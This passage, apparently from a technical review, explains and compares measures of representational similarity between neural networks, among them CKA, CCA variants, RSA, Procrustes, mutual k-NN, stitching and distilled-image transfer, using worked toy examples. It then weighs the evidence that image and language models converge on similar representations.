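where p_A(7) is the probability that A assigns to the image containing a 7. The minimum is high only if all four conditions hold. At least one model must then be wrong, and people can judge which.

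Thirty people rated 720 of these images and 100 ordinary handwritten digits, and another 60 rated similar sets of small colour pictures. Images made to compare two models that had learned only to assign labels usually meant nothing to people, so both models were wrong. The models that best predicted people's judgements had also learned what images of each class look like, but even these models were less accurate than predictions based on other people's judgements. On the ordinary digits alone, the models that had learned only labels did better than the model that did best overall, so the choice of images changed the ranking.

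Skrill, Feather and Norman-Haignere (2025), in *Universally Controversial Stimuli Reveal that Adversarial Robustness Improves DNN Prediction Accuracy*, found an even sharper contrast with sounds. They compared a standard speech network with an adversarially trained version by fitting linear maps from each network's activations to brain responses, much as a linear probe maps embeddings to classes. The two networks predicted responses to natural sounds about equally well. Skrill and colleagues then synthesised sounds for which the networks' predictions were uncorrelated, and played them to six new listeners. The adversarially trained network still predicted their brain responses well, but the standard network's accuracy dropped to almost zero.

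For example, suppose fur and pointed ears always occur together in photographs. Each model's embedding is a single number, which measures fur in model A and ears in model B.

| Image | Fur (A's embedding) | Ears (B's embedding) |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a cat | 6 | 6 |
| Photograph of a lorry | 1 | 1 |
| Metamer of the cat, made with A | 6 | 2 |
| Distilled cat, made with A | 6 | 0 |
| Distilled lorry, made with A | 1 | 0 |

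On photographs, the two models have identical embeddings, so any similarity measure would give them a perfect score. But optimising an image for A changes only the fur and leaves the ears at their starting value. For a metamer, that value comes from random noise and is 2 here, so B embeds the image much closer to a lorry than to a cat. LGM starts from a flat colour without ears, so B gives the distilled cat and the distilled lorry the same embedding, and its probe cannot learn to tell them apart.

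Real features are rarely this easy to separate. A large cat-shaped patch would raise both numbers, which is one reason the pyramid and the augmentations help distilled images transfer.

### Recognising an image and learning from it

All four methods use one or both models to create new images, but they measure different things.

| Method | The images are made so that | What researchers measure |
|---|---|---|
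| Metamers | A's activations match those for a photograph | Whether people or model B recognise the photograph's class |
| STIR | A's embedding matches that of a photograph | Whether B's embedding matches too |
| Controversial stimuli | A and B see different classes | Which model agrees with people |
| Distilled sets | A's probe can learn the classes from them | Whether B's probe can learn the same classes from them |

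A metamer test measures whether images that have nearly the same features in A also have nearly the same features in B. A distilled set contains images chosen to be as useful as possible for training a classifier on A's features, and the test is whether a classifier on B's features can learn the same classes from them. This second test is easier to pass because it trains a new probe for B. Suppose the distilled cat in the example had an ear value of 3 in B and the distilled lorry a value of 2. A probe already trained on photographs, with its boundary at 3.5, halfway between 1 and 6, would classify both as lorries. A new probe trained on the distilled images would put the boundary at 2.5 and still classify real cats and lorries correctly. B can therefore pass even if its features for distilled images are far from its features for photographs, as long as the distilled images differ from one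 another in the right direction.

Distilled sets are also less complete than metamers, because a distilled image only has to separate its class from the others. A late-layer metamer has to reproduce everything the layer encodes about one photograph, which may include the animal's pose and surroundings.

When one model uses more features than the other, transfer should even be better in opposite directions on the two tests. Suppose A now uses both fur and ears, while B uses only ears. As in the earlier example of cat faces and fur, distilled sets should transfer better from B to A. Metamers should transfer better from A to B, because those made with A preserve both features, so B recognises them, while those made with B have random fur, so A may fail to recognise them.

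Running both tests on the same backbones could therefore help explain why DINO-v2's distilled images transfer so well. If DINO-v2 relies on a few features that the other models share, its metamers should do badly on those models. If its metamers also do well, the more likely explanation is that DINO-v2 yields better synthetic images.

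## What do the standard measures of representational similarity count as similar?

Researchers can compare two models on images made for the purpose, such as metamers and distilled images, but in most comparisons they pass the same ordinary images through both models and calculate one number from the two sets of embeddings. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) surveys more than thirty ways to do this. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, 2021) points out that the popular measures disagree even on basic questions, such as whether two networks that differ only in their random starting weights learn similar representations. Much of the disagreement comes from which differences each measure ignores. For example, stretching an embedding space more in some directions than in others can sharply lower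 one score and have no effect on another.

The broadest definition leaves out geometry altogether. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) calls two representations similar if they contain exactly the same information about the input:

I(X; Z₂ | Z₁) = I(X; Z₁ | Z₂) = 0.

Here X is the picture, Z₁ and Z₂ are its two embeddings, and I(X; Z₂ | Z₁) is the information Z₂ adds about the picture once Z₁ is known. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) considers shared information a poor basis for comparing networks. If every step of a network is reversible, all its layers contain the same information, so the raw pixels and the final embedding would count as the same representation. Common measures are stricter and differ mainly in how they respond to linear maps such as rotations and stretches.

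### Four pictures and a stretch

Suppose model A describes each picture with two numbers. The first is high for dark pictures and the second separates cats from vehicles. Model B is the same except that its first number is four times as large.

| Picture | Model A | Model B | Nearest in A | Nearest in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siamese cat | (−1, 2) | (−4, 2) | tabby | van |
| Tabby cat | (1, 2) | (4, 2) | Siamese | lorry |
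| Van | (−1, −2) | (−4, −2) | lorry | Siamese |
| Lorry | (1, −2) | (4, −2) | van | tabby |

Both models contain the same information, and a linear probe trained on all four pictures could separate cats from vehicles in either. But A puts the two cats together, while B puts the pale pictures together and the dark ones together. Most of these measures require each column of numbers to average zero, as the columns do here. With real embeddings, researchers first subtract the average from each column.

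### Canonical correlation

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds the weighted sum of one model's numbers that correlates best with some weighted sum of the other's. If the tables X and Y hold the two models' embeddings, with one row per picture, the first canonical correlation is

ρ₁ = max corr(Xa, Yb), over all lists of weights a and b.

Each later correlation ρᵢ comes from the most correlated pair of sums that don't correlate with the earlier ones. The final score is the average of the ρᵢ, or of their squares. In the example, each number in B is a multiple of the corresponding number in A, so both correlations and the score are 1.

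CCA gives a perfect score to any two models whose embeddings differ only by an invertible linear map. This might be justified because the next layer of a network could undo such a map by adjusting its weights. Kornblith and colleagues raise two objections. First, the measure is uninformative if a model has at least as many dimensions as there are pictures, because a linear map can then turn its embeddings into almost any others. On the 100 distilled images of ImageNet-100, for example, two unrelated models with 768 dimensions would have perfect canonical correlations. Second, stretching a space changes how a network learns from it, because gradient descent first learns the directions in which the data vary most.

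Two variants are meant to reduce the influence of unimportant directions. *SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) first keeps only the directions that explain most of the variance, usually 99%, and then applies CCA to those. The paper describes the result as unaffected by any linear map or shift, but Kornblith and colleagues note that this holds only if the same directions are kept. For example, darkness accounts for 20% of the variance in model A and 80% in model B. At a threshold of 99%, both directions are kept in both models and SVCCA is 1. At 75%, only the cat-vehicle direction is kept in A and only darkness in B, so SVCCA is 0 because the two are uncorrelated.

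Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, instead keep all the correlations but give them different weights. Their projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) is

PWCCA = Σ αᵢρᵢ / Σ αᵢ, with αᵢ = Σⱼ |⟨hᵢ, xⱼ⟩|,

where hᵢ is the i-th weighted sum from the first model and xⱼ is column j of that model's table. A correlation counts for more if its weighted sum resembles many of the model's original numbers. The weights come from only one of the two models, so exchanging the models can change the score. In the example PWCCA is still 1, because no weighting can lower an average of ones.

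### Kernels, distances and rotations

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares the two tables of inner products between pictures. With centred embeddings, K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ,

CKA = Σᵢⱼ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √( Σᵢⱼ Kᵢⱼ² · Σᵢⱼ Lᵢⱼ² ).

These are the Siamese cat's inner products with all four pictures:

| | Siamese | Tabby | Van | Lorry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In A | 5 | 3 | −3 | −5 |
| In B | 20 | −12 | 12 | −20 |

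Multiplying the two rows entry by entry and summing gives 100 − 36 − 36 + 100 = 128. The other three pictures give the same total, so the numerator is 512. The denominator is √(272 × 4,352) = 1,088, so CKA is 0.47. A rotation or a uniform change of scale would have left CKA at 1.

Kornblith and colleagues show that CKA amounts to a form of CCA in which each direction counts in proportion to its variance. They think this weighting is right because networks trained from different starting weights tend to share their high-variance directions. CKA can also use other kernels, such as exp(−d²/2σ²) for two pictures at distance d. A small σ makes the score depend mostly on pictures that are close together.

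Representational similarity analysis (RSA) comes from neuroscience. It lists the distances between all pairs of pictures in each model and correlates the two lists. In the example, each list contains three different values, each of them twice:

| Pairs | Distance in A | Distance in B |
|---|---|---|
| Siamese–tabby, van–lorry | 2 | 8 |
| Siamese–van, tabby–lorry | 4 | 4 |
| Siamese–lorry, tabby–van | 4.47 | 8.94 |

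Pearson's correlation between the lists is −0.16. Spearman's, which compares only the order of the distances, is 0.5. The choice of distance also matters, because rotating a space doesn't change Euclidean distances but does change some others that researchers use in RSA.

The Procrustes distance measures what remains of the difference between two sets of embeddings after rotating or reflecting one set to fit the other as well as possible:

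d(X, Y) = min ‖XQ − Y‖, over all rotations and reflections Q.

*Estimating Shape Distances on Neural Representations with Limited Samples* (2023) explains that the Procrustes distance depends on the overall scale of the embeddings, but the corresponding angle does not. Ding and colleagues remove the scale by dividing each table of embeddings by its overall size, which keeps the squared distance between 0 and 2. In the example, the squared distance is 0.4 rather than 0 because a rotation can't undo the stretch.

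### Who is near whom

The stretch changes every picture's nearest neighbour, so the mutual k-NN score, which is the average share of common neighbours, is 0 when k = 1. The Jaccard score is similar, but it divides the number of common neighbours by the number of pictures in at least one of the two sets of neighbours. If two models share 5 of a picture's 10 neighbours, that picture contributes 0.5 to mutual k-NN and 5/15, or 0.33, to the Jaccard score. The two scores rank the agreement on any single picture in the same way, so evidence about one is largely evidence about the other. Huh and colleagues also used CKNNA, a version of CKA that counts only pairs of pictures that are near neighbours in both models. *RL's Razor* (2025) gives the formula.

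Neighbour scores differ from CKA in two ways, which You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, separate. One is scale, since mutual k-NN compares each picture only with those closest to it, while CKA uses all pairs. The other is whether the numerical distances matter or only which pictures are related. To compare relations across the whole space without using their lengths, You and colleagues connect all n pictures with the n − 1 links that have the smallest total length, known as a minimum spanning tree. Their score is the share of links that the two models' trees have in common. In the example, the trees share two of their three links, although the models don't agree on a single nearest neighbour. (With only four pictures, much of this overlap could be accidental.)

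They also define versions of both scores that take distance into account. Each shared link counts for

exp( −|log d_A − log d_B| / τ ),

where d_A and d_B are its lengths in the two models, after dividing by a typical distance in each. A large τ gives nearly full credit to every shared link, and a small τ gives credit only if the lengths almost match.

*From Plato to Aristotle* orders measures like these by strictness. Two models with the same distances must also have the same order of distances, and therefore the same neighbours, but the reverse isn't true. A nonlinear change to all the distances that preserves their order leaves mutual k-NN at 1 but can lower CKA. High neighbour agreement is therefore consistent with low CKA.

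### Using one model's embedding in another

Functional comparisons ask whether one model's embedding can do the work of another's. The simplest is linear prediction, which fits a table of weights W that turns model X's embeddings into model Y's. The score is the share of Y's variance that the fit explains:

R² = 1 − min ‖Y − XW‖² / ‖Y‖².

Dividing the first number by four turns B into A exactly, so R² is 1 in both directions. But R² can differ between the two directions. If a third model, C, kept only the darkness number from A, A would predict C perfectly, while C would explain only 20% of A's variance. Because a flexible map can fit almost anything on a small sample, researchers should measure R² on pictures they didn't use for the fit.

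Model stitching joins the first half of one network to the second half of another. Researchers freeze both halves and train only a small adapter between them, so that for a picture x the stitched network computes

B_late( s( A_early(x) ) ),

where s is the adapter. If the stitched network performs nearly as well as B, the second half of B can use what the first half of A provides. A linear adapter would undo the stretch in the example without any loss. Classifier inheritance, which Xia and colleagues used with distilled images, is close to stitching at the last layer, except that they fitted the map to match embeddings instead of training it on the task.

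In *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) stitched together pairs of networks that predict how a scene will change after an action. They froze layers from both networks, trained small nonlinear adapters between them and measured how often the combined network could plan a successful sequence of actions. They used this test alongside mutual k-NN because similar neighbourhoods alone don't guarantee that one network can use another's embedding for planning.

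A successful stitch is only limited evidence that two models have similar representations. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (Ciernik et al., 2024) describes stitching as a measure of compatibility, not similarity. The adapter, especially a nonlinear one, may substantially change the first half's output, and it has to pass on only the information the second half needs. Two models could therefore represent backgrounds very differently and still stitch well for a task that involves only the objects.

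Relative representations, which Li and colleagues credit to Moschella and colleagues, avoid training altogether. They describe each picture by its similarity to a few fixed anchor pictures:

r(x) = ( cos(φ(x), φ(a₁)), …, cos(φ(x), φ(aₘ)) ),

where φ gives a model's embedding and a₁ to aₘ are the anchors. With the two cats as anchors, the van is (−0.6, −1) in model A and (0.6, −1) in model B. A rotation or a uniform change of scale would have no effect on these numbers, so two models that differ only in those ways have the same relative representations. A classifier trained on one model's relative representations can then work on the other's without an adapter.

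The nearest-neighbour test by Cazenavette and colleagues already calculates relative representations, with the distilled images as anchors, but it uses only the highest cosine for each photograph. Comparing the full lists of cosines from the source and target models would give more information about the models' similarity than accuracy does, and the comparison itself would need no labels.

### What leaves each score unchanged

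The table shows which transformations of one model's embeddings leave each score unchanged. The entries for the standard measures come from Kornblith and colleagues and the survey by Klabunde and colleagues. The entries for stitching, relative representations and distilled sets follow from how those methods work.

| Measure | Rotation | Uniform scaling | Any invertible linear map | Data needed | Labels |
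|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCA | yes | yes | yes | many more pictures than dimensions | no |
| SVCCA | yes | yes | only if the same directions survive | more pictures than surviving directions | no |
| PWCCA | only for the model without weights | yes | only for the model without weights | many more pictures than dimensions | no |
| Linear CKA | yes | yes | no | any shared pictures | no |
| RSA with Euclidean distances | yes | yes | no | any shared pictures | no |
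| Procrustes | yes | only after normalising | no | any shared pictures | no |
| Mutual k-NN, Jaccard | yes | yes | no | more than k shared pictures | no |
| Linear prediction | yes | yes | only for the predicting model | pictures to fit the map and others to test it | no |
| Stitching with a linear adapter | yes | yes | yes | pictures to train the adapter, access to both networks' layers | usually |
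| Relative representations | yes | yes | no | anchors and other shared pictures | no |
| Cross-model accuracy of a distilled set | yes | yes, or nearly | not in general | labelled photographs, the source model's weights | yes |

The last row may be surprising, since a linear probe can undo any invertible linear map if it has enough data. But a distilled set contains only one image per class. Suppose the training images are simply the tabby and the van. In model A, the nearest-neighbour classifier labels all four pictures correctly. In model B, the Siamese cat makes a smaller angle with the van than with the tabby, and the lorry a smaller angle with the tabby than with the van. Accuracy falls to 50%, although B is only a stretched copy of A. A trained probe runs into the same problem because two images can't show it that darkness is irrelevant. (Uniform scaling can also affect a trained probe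 slightly, in much the same way as a different learning rate.)

Well-made distilled images could avoid this problem. In A, the average cat embedding is (0, 2) and the average vehicle embedding is (0, −2). Images with these embeddings would not differ in darkness, so the stretch would have no such difference to exaggerate, and they would give 100% accuracy in both models. Linear Gradient Matching roughly reproduces the pattern of the class averages, so its images may transfer across a stretch better than we would expect from mutual k-NN. But this assumes that B responds to the synthetic images as a stretched copy of A would, which often isn't true of real models.

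### From similar geometry to similar predictions

A similarity score is more useful if it says something about what probes can learn from the two models. Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, prove that CKA and CCA do. Let z be any target with one number per picture, such as 1 for cats and −1 for vehicles. They choose the weights w of a linear predictor Xw to maximise

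(1/M) · zᵀXw − ½ · wᵀGw,

where M is the number of pictures and the second term penalises large weights in a way that depends on G. The best predictor gives K_X z, with K_X = (1/M) · XG⁻¹Xᵀ, and the same procedure gives K_Y z for the other model. The agreement between the two predictions is their inner product, zᵀK_XK_Yz. Averaged over random targets whose entries are uncorrelated and have variance 1, it equals the trace of K_XK_Y. After normalisation, this average is CKA if G penalises all weights equally, and the mean squared canonical correlation if G is the covariance matrix of the embeddings.

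In the four-picture example, an equal penalty on all weights gives these prediction strengths:

| Target | Strength in A | Strength in B |
|---|---|---|
| Cat or vehicle | 4 | 4 |
| Dark or pale | 1 | 16 |

CKA is then (4×4 + 1×16) / √((4² + 1²)(4² + 16²)) = 32/68, again 0.47. CCA's penalty depends on the size of the predictions instead of the weights, so all four strengths equal 1. CKA can therefore be low even when a probe can learn the same things from both models, because the probe may need larger weights for some of them in one model than in the other.

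The average also includes targets that nobody would want to predict. Two models could agree closely on the 1,000 ImageNet classes and disagree on most other ways of dividing the photographs. Harvey and colleagues suggest that researchers could fix the target instead of averaging over random ones. The accuracy of a distilled set is similar because it concerns one particular set of classes. However, Harvey and colleagues' results cover linear regression, not classifiers.

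They also prove that a small Procrustes distance guarantees a small average difference between the two models' predictions. The reverse can fail if the models differ slightly in many directions, which they illustrate with pairs of random 50-by-50 matrices, not trained networks. In the four-picture example, with the kernels scaled to a trace of 1, the squared Procrustes distance is 0.4 and the average squared difference between predictions is 0.72. If each model instead repeated the same pattern 100 times over 200 dimensions, the Procrustes distance wouldn't change, but the average squared difference would fall to 0.0072. The models wouldn't agree any better, because their predictions would weaken by the same factor, and CKA would still be 0.47.

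### Testing the measures on networks

Researchers have no independent record of how similar two networks are, so they test the measures on cases where they can defend an expected answer. Kornblith and colleagues trained ten copies of a ten-layer image network from different starting weights. For each layer of one copy, they looked for the most similar layer in another, expecting it to be the layer at the same depth. Linear CKA found the expected layer 99.3% of the time, compared with 45.4% for linear prediction, 15.1% for the better version of SVCCA and 11.1% for PWCCA. On transformers, where all the layers have the same width, every measure did reasonably well, so CKA's large lead seems to depend on the architecture.

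Ding and colleagues point out that a good measure should also react when a representation loses something important. They removed directions from the last layer of BERT, a language model, starting with those of lowest variance. They counted a change as detectable once it exceeded the distance between two BERTs with different starting weights.

| Measure | Directions removed before detection | Probe accuracy by then, from 80% |
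|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes | about 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

The probe classified film reviews as positive or negative, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. It had lost more than half of its advantage over guessing by the time CKA detected the change, because CKA gives most of the weight to high-variance directions. PWCCA has the opposite weakness. It measures a larger distance between the seventh layers of two BERTs with different starting weights than between the seventh layer and any other layer of the same network.

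For a more systematic test, Ding and colleagues took the most accurate network or layer in a collection as a reference. They then checked whether those that a measure placed further from the reference also differed more from it in accuracy. The table gives Spearman correlations, where 1 would mean that ranking the collection by distance and by accuracy gap would give the same order. The image networks have too many dimensions for PWCCA.

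| What varies | Accuracy on | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT: starting weights and layer | question answering (probe) | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| BERT: starting weights and layer | film reviews (probe) | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| BERT: starting weights and removed directions | film reviews (probe) | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| BERT: fine-tuning | sentences that defeat a word-overlap shortcut | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
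| BERT: pre-training and fine-tuning | sentences with antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| BERT: pre-training and fine-tuning | sentences with numbers | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| ResNet-14: starting weights and layer | CIFAR-100 (probe) | 0.49 | 0.51 | – |
| ResNet-14: starting weights and layer | house numbers (probe) | 0.36 | 0.37 | – |
| ResNet-14: starting weights | corrupted CIFAR-10 images | 0.06 | 0.04 | – |

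Procrustes does nearly as well as the best measure on every test, so Ding and colleagues recommend it as a starting point for developing better ones. But results vary much more between tests than between measures. All the measures track the large changes from layer to layer in BERT, and none predicts which image networks will perform well on corrupted images.

*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024) extended this approach to 24 measures, 14 architectures and seven datasets of images, text and graphs. Two of its six tests check whether networks that a measure rates as less similar also differ more in accuracy or in their individual predictions. Three others use groups of networks designed to differ, because they were trained on partly random labels, on images with artificial shortcuts, or with different amounts of augmentation. A measure should rate networks from the same group as more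 similar than networks from different groups. The last test checks whether it rates neighbouring layers as more similar than distant ones.

These are the results for ResNet-18 on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. The columns for labels, shortcuts and augmentation show how well each measure separates the groups, where 1 means perfect separation. The other columns show rank correlations.

| Measure | Accuracy gap | Prediction gap | Random labels | Shortcuts | Augmentation | Layer order |
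|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.36 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| RSA | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Jaccard | −0.11 | 0.36 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.55 |
| Procrustes, normalised | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| Linear prediction | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.55 |
| PWCCA | −0.02 | 0.13 | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| SVCCA | 0.29 | 0.21 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

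No measure is best for every kind of model. Across all the tests, CKA ranks first for language models, eighth for image models and eleventh for graph models. Klabunde and colleagues recommend the Jaccard score for image models, and this recommendation also gives some support to mutual k-NN. But it depends on averages over several architectures and datasets. For ResNet-18 in the table, CKA does at least as well as Jaccard on five of the six tests.

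Most of the measures almost perfectly separate networks that rely on different shortcuts. So they could probably detect that two models use different cues, as DINO-v2 and MoCo-v3 seem to do on Spawrious, but only the distilled images suggest what those cues are.

The correlations with accuracy and predictions are much weaker, at 0.36 or less in the table. They aren't directly comparable to the correlation of 0.83 between mutual k-NN and the transfer of distilled images. The networks in *ReSi*'s accuracy and prediction tests differ only in their random seeds, whereas CLIP, DINO-v2, EVA-02 and MoCo-v3 differ in their training data and training objectives. Large differences between models are easier to detect.

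### Similar on which pictures?

Even with a fixed measure, the similarity of two models depends on the images used to compare them. Ciernik and colleagues calculated linear CKA for every pair among 64 image models on 23 datasets, including everyday photographs, textures, aircraft and medical images. For each pair of datasets, they correlated the two sets of scores to see whether pairs of models that were relatively similar on one dataset were also relatively similar on the other.

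The correlation averaged 0.756, with a standard deviation of 0.124. Ciernik and colleagues call the order of the scores "largely consistent" but conclude that similarities "rarely transfer" between datasets. These statements are compatible because the first is about relative scores and the second is about their actual values. A correlation of 0.756 also means that scores on one dataset explain only about 57% of the variation in scores on another. RSA and a version of CKA that emphasises nearby pictures gave similar results to linear CKA.

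The training goal affected how consistent similarities were across datasets more than the architecture or size of the model did. Similarities among self-supervised models, which learn from images without labels or captions, were the most consistent, and those between image-text models and models trained on labels were the least. Ciernik and colleagues suggest that captions and labels tie a model's features to particular categories, and that these features may not suit pictures of other things. They caution that the effects of the training goal and the training data are hard to separate, since only the image-text models had learned from the largest datasets.

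This matters for the six mutual k-NN scores used in the comparison with distilled images. DINO-v2 and MoCo-v3 are self-supervised, so their similarity may change relatively little on other pictures. CLIP learned from captions, and the three scores that involve it could change more. Some of the six scores differ by only 0.01, so a small change could reverse their order. Distilled sets have the same limitation, since each covers the classes of a single dataset.

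The dataset also affects whether models with similar representations perform similarly. On ImageNet-1k, Ciernik and colleagues found only a weak link between the CKA of two models and the difference in their accuracy, and many pairs of accurate models had quite different representations. On datasets limited to one kind of object, such as flowers, the link was strong and there were no such pairs. One explanation they offer is that models can classify varied photographs using many strategies, including relying on backgrounds, while telling similar flowers apart requires particular details that every good model has to represent.

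## What is the evidence that representations converge?

Huh and colleagues hold that networks represent data in more similar ways as they become more capable. Their evidence comes from comparing 78 image models with one another, and image models with language models. However, on ImageNet-1k, Ciernik and colleagues found many pairs of accurate image models whose representations were quite different, which fits poorly with this claim.

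### Seventy-eight image models

To measure competence, Huh and colleagues trained linear probes on 19 classification tasks, some with ordinary photographs and others with specialised or artificial pictures. A model counted as solving a task if it reached at least 80% of the best accuracy among the 78 models. They then grouped the models by the number of tasks solved and averaged the mutual k-NN scores, computed on photographs of places, within each group. Similarity within groups rose with the number of tasks solved, and the strong models were much more alike than the weak ones.

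The collection is lopsided, however, with 17 vision transformers trained on large sets of photographs and 61 ResNets, an older convolutional design. One ResNet had random weights. The other 60 were trained with contrastive learning, 56 of them on datasets other than ImageNet and Places, many of which were synthetic. Networks trained only on synthetic images probably solve few tasks, and those trained on different synthetic images probably have dissimilar representations. The more competent models in this experiment therefore also tend to share more training data, and either competence or shared data could explain the trend.

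### Pictures and their captions

Comparing an image model with a language model removes much of this problem, because they share no inputs. Huh and colleagues used 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. The image model embeds the pictures, the language model embeds the captions, and the mutual k-NN score measures how closely a picture's neighbours match those of its caption.

The language models came from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families. Huh and colleagues measured the models' ability by how well they predicted 4 million tokens of web text. Alignment with the image models increased roughly linearly with this ability. Better image models also aligned better with the language models. CLIP, which learned from captions, had the highest alignment of the image models, and its alignment fell after further training to classify ImageNet photographs.

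The trend towards convergence is clearer than the agreement reached so far. At the highest score, 0.16, a picture and its caption share on average 1.6 of their ten nearest neighbours. This is well above chance, but most of the neighbours still differ. Each score also comes from the pair of layers that agreed most, which biases the scores upward.

Part of the gap may come from captions that leave out detail. Huh and colleagues had a language model shorten very detailed picture descriptions to various lengths, and longer descriptions gave higher alignment. An earlier experiment by Merullo and colleagues, which Huh and colleagues cite, also suggests that the score understates what the two kinds of model share. A single linear map from an image model into a language model was enough to caption pictures and answer questions about them well.

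### Three pressures towards convergence

Huh and colleagues propose three reasons why capable models should become alike.

- **More tasks.** Fewer representations work for a thousand tasks than for ten, so models that handle many tasks have fewer options left.
- **More capacity.** If one representation is best, a large model is more likely to be able to express it. Two small models may each settle for a different approximation.
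- **A bias towards simplicity.** A large model could solve the same tasks in many complicated ways, but deep networks tend to find simple solutions, and Huh and colleagues expect the tendency to strengthen with size.

The argument from tasks is weaker than it looks because, as the example of the stretched space showed, tasks constrain what information an embedding contains more than how it arranges that information. Something else must determine the arrangement, and the bias towards simplicity is the best candidate of the three explanations. The argument from capacity assumes that models with different training goals have similar optima, which is close to what the hypothesis claims.

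The 78 models differ in size, data and training goal at once, so we can't use their scores to separate the effects of these pressures. Bangachev and colleagues tried to separate them statistically by fitting the alignment of 435 pairs of image, text and multimodal representations to properties such as model size, depth, release date and amount of training data. Alignment was higher when the model with less training data had seen more text or more images, and when the older model in the pair was released more recently. This fits the idea that scale makes models' representations more similar, but recent models trained on a lot of data are also likely to share more of that data.

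### Similarity as co-occurrence

Huh and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that contrastive learners recover how often things occur together. Suppose cats and sofas each appear in 10% of moments, and appear together in 4%. If they were independent, they would appear together in 1%. If the learner sees as many genuine pairs as random ones, the odds that a cat-sofa pair is genuine are 4 to 1. Lorries also appear in 10% of moments, but with sofas in only 0.1%, so the odds for a lorry-sofa pair are 1 to 10.

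Training pushes the inner product of the two embeddings towards the logarithm of these odds, which is the pair's pointwise mutual information. This is 1.39 for cat and sofa and −2.30 for lorry and sofa. If genuine pairs instead make up a share p of all pairs, every target shifts by the same constant, log [ p / (1 − p) ].

However, not every table of numbers can be a table of inner products. Huh and colleagues prove that this one can if different events never occur together more often than chance and the ratios for all pairs are nearly equal. The cat and the sofa break this condition, but the condition is sufficient, not necessary. Huh and colleagues add that models can converge without matching the table exactly.

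Bangachev and colleagues raise four further difficulties:

- Co-occurrence statistics may differ between datasets and between modalities. Writers seldom mention that a sheep is white, for example, though photographs show it every time.
- A table covering billions of observations would have to be simple enough for embeddings of at most about 4,000 dimensions to reproduce it, and they know of no evidence that it is.
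- Models such as CLIP also learn the scale of their scores during training, which changes the optimum.
- Many of the models that align, including language models, don't learn by this kind of contrast.

A small experiment with colours partly addresses the last point. Huh and colleagues sampled 300,000 pairs of nearby pixels from small photographs and calculated which colours occur together more often than by chance. They also embedded sentences about 20 colour words with two language models. One of these, RoBERTa, was trained to predict missing words rather than by contrastive learning. They built a three-dimensional map of the colours from each source. After rotation and rescaling, all the maps roughly resembled a standard map of how people perceive colour differences. This is one of the few results that compare models with something outside them, but it covers only 20 colours, and Huh and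 colleagues compared the maps by eye.

Missing information also limits convergence between models of other senses. Touch can convey an object's shape but not its colour, so a model of touch could match a model of vision only up to the information they share. Huh and colleagues have not seen the same convergence in robotics. They also don't expect it in systems built for one narrow purpose, because those systems may do better with shortcuts.

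### Newer language models and larger collections

The comparison of pictures and captions has since had two substantial re-tests. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke and colleagues kept the 1,024 Wikipedia pictures as queries but searched for their neighbours in much larger collections. These are the scores for DINO-v2 and the language model OpenLLaMA:

| Collection searched | k = 1 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|
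| 1,024 pairs | 0.058 | 0.135 |
| 15 million pairs | 0.001 | 0.008 |

In a small collection, the nearest neighbours are often not very near, and two models may agree on them only because there are few alternatives. Suppose the query is a photograph of a car. Among a thousand pictures there may be only one other car, and it will be the nearest neighbour in both models. Among millions, the image model's nearest neighbour may be a car in the same pose, while the language model's is a caption about the same make of car, so the models disagree even though both neighbours are reasonable.

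Even a score of 0.008 is about 12,000 times the chance level for 15 million pictures, so the agreement is not an accident. Koepke and colleagues reply that identical representations would agree at every level of detail. Their best evidence is a control in which the scores of two models of the same modality stayed stable as the collection grew. Large collections therefore don't make agreement impossible, and the drop in agreement between pictures and captions reflects a real difference in how the models arrange similar things. If k grows with the collection so that it always covers the nearest 1%, the agreement between pictures and captions is stable too. Image and language models seem to share broad categories but not the finer order within them.

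Koepke and colleagues also found that the trend flattens for recent language models and weakens greatly when the collection contains a million pairs. In *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) think the captions are part of the cause. They compared 21 language models with DINOv3, the successor to DINO-v2, on several sets of 1,024 pairs, and correlated the alignment scores with accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

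| Captions | Correlation with MMLU accuracy | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| CC3M, short and synthetic | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| Wikipedia, short and noisy | 0.46 | 0.03 |
| DOCCI, long and written by people | 0.66 | 0.001 |
| DOCCI, shortened to a tenth | 0.59 | 0.005 |

The trend was still clear with the shortened captions, so informative content seems to matter more than length. But with only 21 models, the correlations are imprecise. Fisher's transformation gives 95% intervals of 0.32 to 0.85 for the full DOCCI captions and 0.04 to 0.74 for Wikipedia, and models from the same family aren't really independent. The trend also depends on the ability tested. On DOCCI, alignment correlated strongly with accuracy on science questions (0.73) but not significantly with accuracy on school mathematics. Huh and colleagues, however, had found that better-aligned models were also better at mathematics.

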